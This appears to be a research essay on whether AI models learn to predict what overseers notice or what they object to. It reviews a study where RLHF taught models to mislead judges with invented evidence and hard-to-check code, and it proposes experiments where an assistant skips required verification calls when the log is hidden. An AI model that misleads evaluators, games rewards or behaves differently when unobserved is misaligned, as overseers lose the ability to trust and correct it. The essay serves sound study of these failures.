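
The best-known evidence that training can teach a model to mislead human judges comes from an older paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They then gave people only three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

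The people under time pressure took no part in the training. For the passages, the reward came from two programs that imitate human judgements, one trained on the judgements of people who assessed answers to this kind of question with no time limit, and the other on users' votes between chatbot replies. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues first watched how people check code and found that they wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple. They therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest available tests.

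Approval went up in every case, while the share of correct work barely changed:

| | Passages, reward from judgements of this task | Passages, reward from general votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rise in human approval** | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| **Judges' error rate, before and after training** | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| **Wrong work that judges approved** | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

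After training, the first model was more likely to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The second wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for.

The second model may have learned where people look. But its reward was a single yes or no based on two simple tests, and trial and error could find programs that pass them without the model representing the people who would run them. A model that predicted people's verdicts would lead to the same programs. The tests agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), so programs that did well on the tests were likely to do well with people too.

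The experiment reveals even less about an objection model, because the judges always objected to the same thing. All of them were there to reject wrong work, and Wen and colleagues paid them more for judging correctly. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish a model that had learned only what people miss from one that had also learned why they object to wrong answers.

One could test whether the trained programmer has a usable model of what judges notice, or has only learned which programs earn a reward, by telling it that its next judge always tries very large numbers, which the original judges rarely did. If it has such a model, it should take more care over large numbers. Otherwise, the information should make little difference.

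The result may also depend on the length of the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words). Llama 2, the model that answered the questions, can normally process only 4,096 tokens at a time, so it probably couldn't read a typical passage in full. That would have made it very difficult to give more correct answers, and arguing more convincingly may have been its main remaining way to increase its reward. A stronger model that could read the whole passage might gain more reward from answering correctly.

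### What goes on inside the models

A model's behaviour does not always show which knowledge it used, so researchers also study its internal activity. They often use a *probe*, a small program trained to read some fact from that activity.

Probes have found traces in language models of knowledge relevant to both predictions. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang could read from a model's internal activity whether a character in a story held a certain belief, and changing that activity changed the model's answers. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its own upcoming refusal. Strengthening the refusal representation made the model refuse harmless requests without making it represent them as harmful. This fits METR's observation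 that a model may do something even when it can identify it as unwanted.

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. This is closer to predicting what humans would notice, but a model that can tell it is being tested may still be unable to predict which of its actions anyone will look at.

These results don't show that a model represents "this is forbidden" and "this would be seen" separately. To show that, researchers would have to vary the two independently in the same set of cases. In ordinary text they tend to go together, because people hide what others would object to. A probe trained on such text to find "forbidden" might be detecting "hidden" instead and still look accurate.

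Probes can also miss what is there. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own models. Those models may have had no internal sign of misleading anyone, as we would expect if they had only learned what earns a reward, or they may have had a different sign from the one in the deliberately trained model.

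### Varying visibility and acceptability separately

An experiment that could tell the views apart would keep the act the same and independently vary what the overseer can see and what she objects to.

Suppose the bookkeeping assistant can phone a supplier to confirm its bank details before paying, and that it gets a better score for working faster, so skipping the call always pays. In half the runs, the reviewer's screen includes a log of the calls. In the other half it doesn't. Independently of that, half the runs include a note from the reviewer that calls to long-standing suppliers are optional, and the other half a note that she wants every call made. The assistant's choices would then depend on what guides it:

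| What guides the assistant | Log visible, calls required | Log visible, calls optional | Log not visible, calls required | Log not visible, calls optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection model only** | calls | calls | skips | skips |
| **Objection model only** | calls | skips | calls | skips |
| **Both, to avoid penalties** | calls | skips | skips | skips |
| **The score for speed alone** | skips | skips | skips | skips |

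Real assistants would be less consistent, so researchers would compare percentages. They would measure how much more the requirement reduces skipping when the reviewer can see the log than when she can't. If it reduces skipping by 60 percentage points when she can see the log and by 10 when she can't, the assistant is mostly avoiding penalties. If it reduces skipping by 60 points either way, the assistant is following her wishes or wrongly believes that she sees everything. Asking the assistant afterwards what she could see would help distinguish these two explanations.

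The experiment would need roughly 350 runs for each of the four combinations to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the two effects. METR's 20 runs per prompt were enough to show that o3 often exploited the scoring, but they would be far too few for this experiment.

A verdict predictor could learn the third row of the table from penalties alone if its training had included all four combinations. To rule that out, researchers could train an assistant only on months when the log was hidden, then mention in a memo that an outside auditor will read the log from now on. An assistant with separate models could start making the required calls, but nothing in a pure verdict predictor's training would lead it to do so.

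The view that noticing depends on objections needs a further test. The researchers could add a news story about criminals who send firms false bank details, without mentioning what the reviewer will check, and ask the assistant to predict where she will look next. If it now predicts that she will ask for the call log, they could suppress the internal activity that represents her objections and ask again. The result would support this view if the assistant no longer made that prediction. If it still did, the result would favour the view that a detection model can work on its own, provided that the suppression had removed the assistant's knowledge of her objections.

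Researchers could test whether capable models learn to predict both what a reviewer would notice and what the reviewer would object to, even when training requires only the first. They could take an assistant that was penalized in training only according to whether the reviewer could see its actions, and look for a representation of what the reviewer objects to. A language model would probably already have one from its pretraining text, so the more interesting comparison is with an assistant that learned entirely by trial and error in a simulated office.

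The prompt should mention the log and the rule about calls only in passing, and questions to the assistant should come after it has acted, because the SimpleToM results suggest that asking a model directly what someone knows can change what it does with the answer.

Human reviewers should first list what they noticed and then, once they have seen everything, mark what they object to. This would separately record noticing and objecting, which a single approval combines. Lang and Forré also distinguish the two.

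The assistant might also suspect that it is in an experiment and that somebody is reading the log even when it is hidden from the reviewer. It would then still make the required calls, just as an assistant that cares about the reviewer's wishes would. To tell the two kinds of assistant apart, the researchers would have to measure whether the assistant believed that nobody would see the log.
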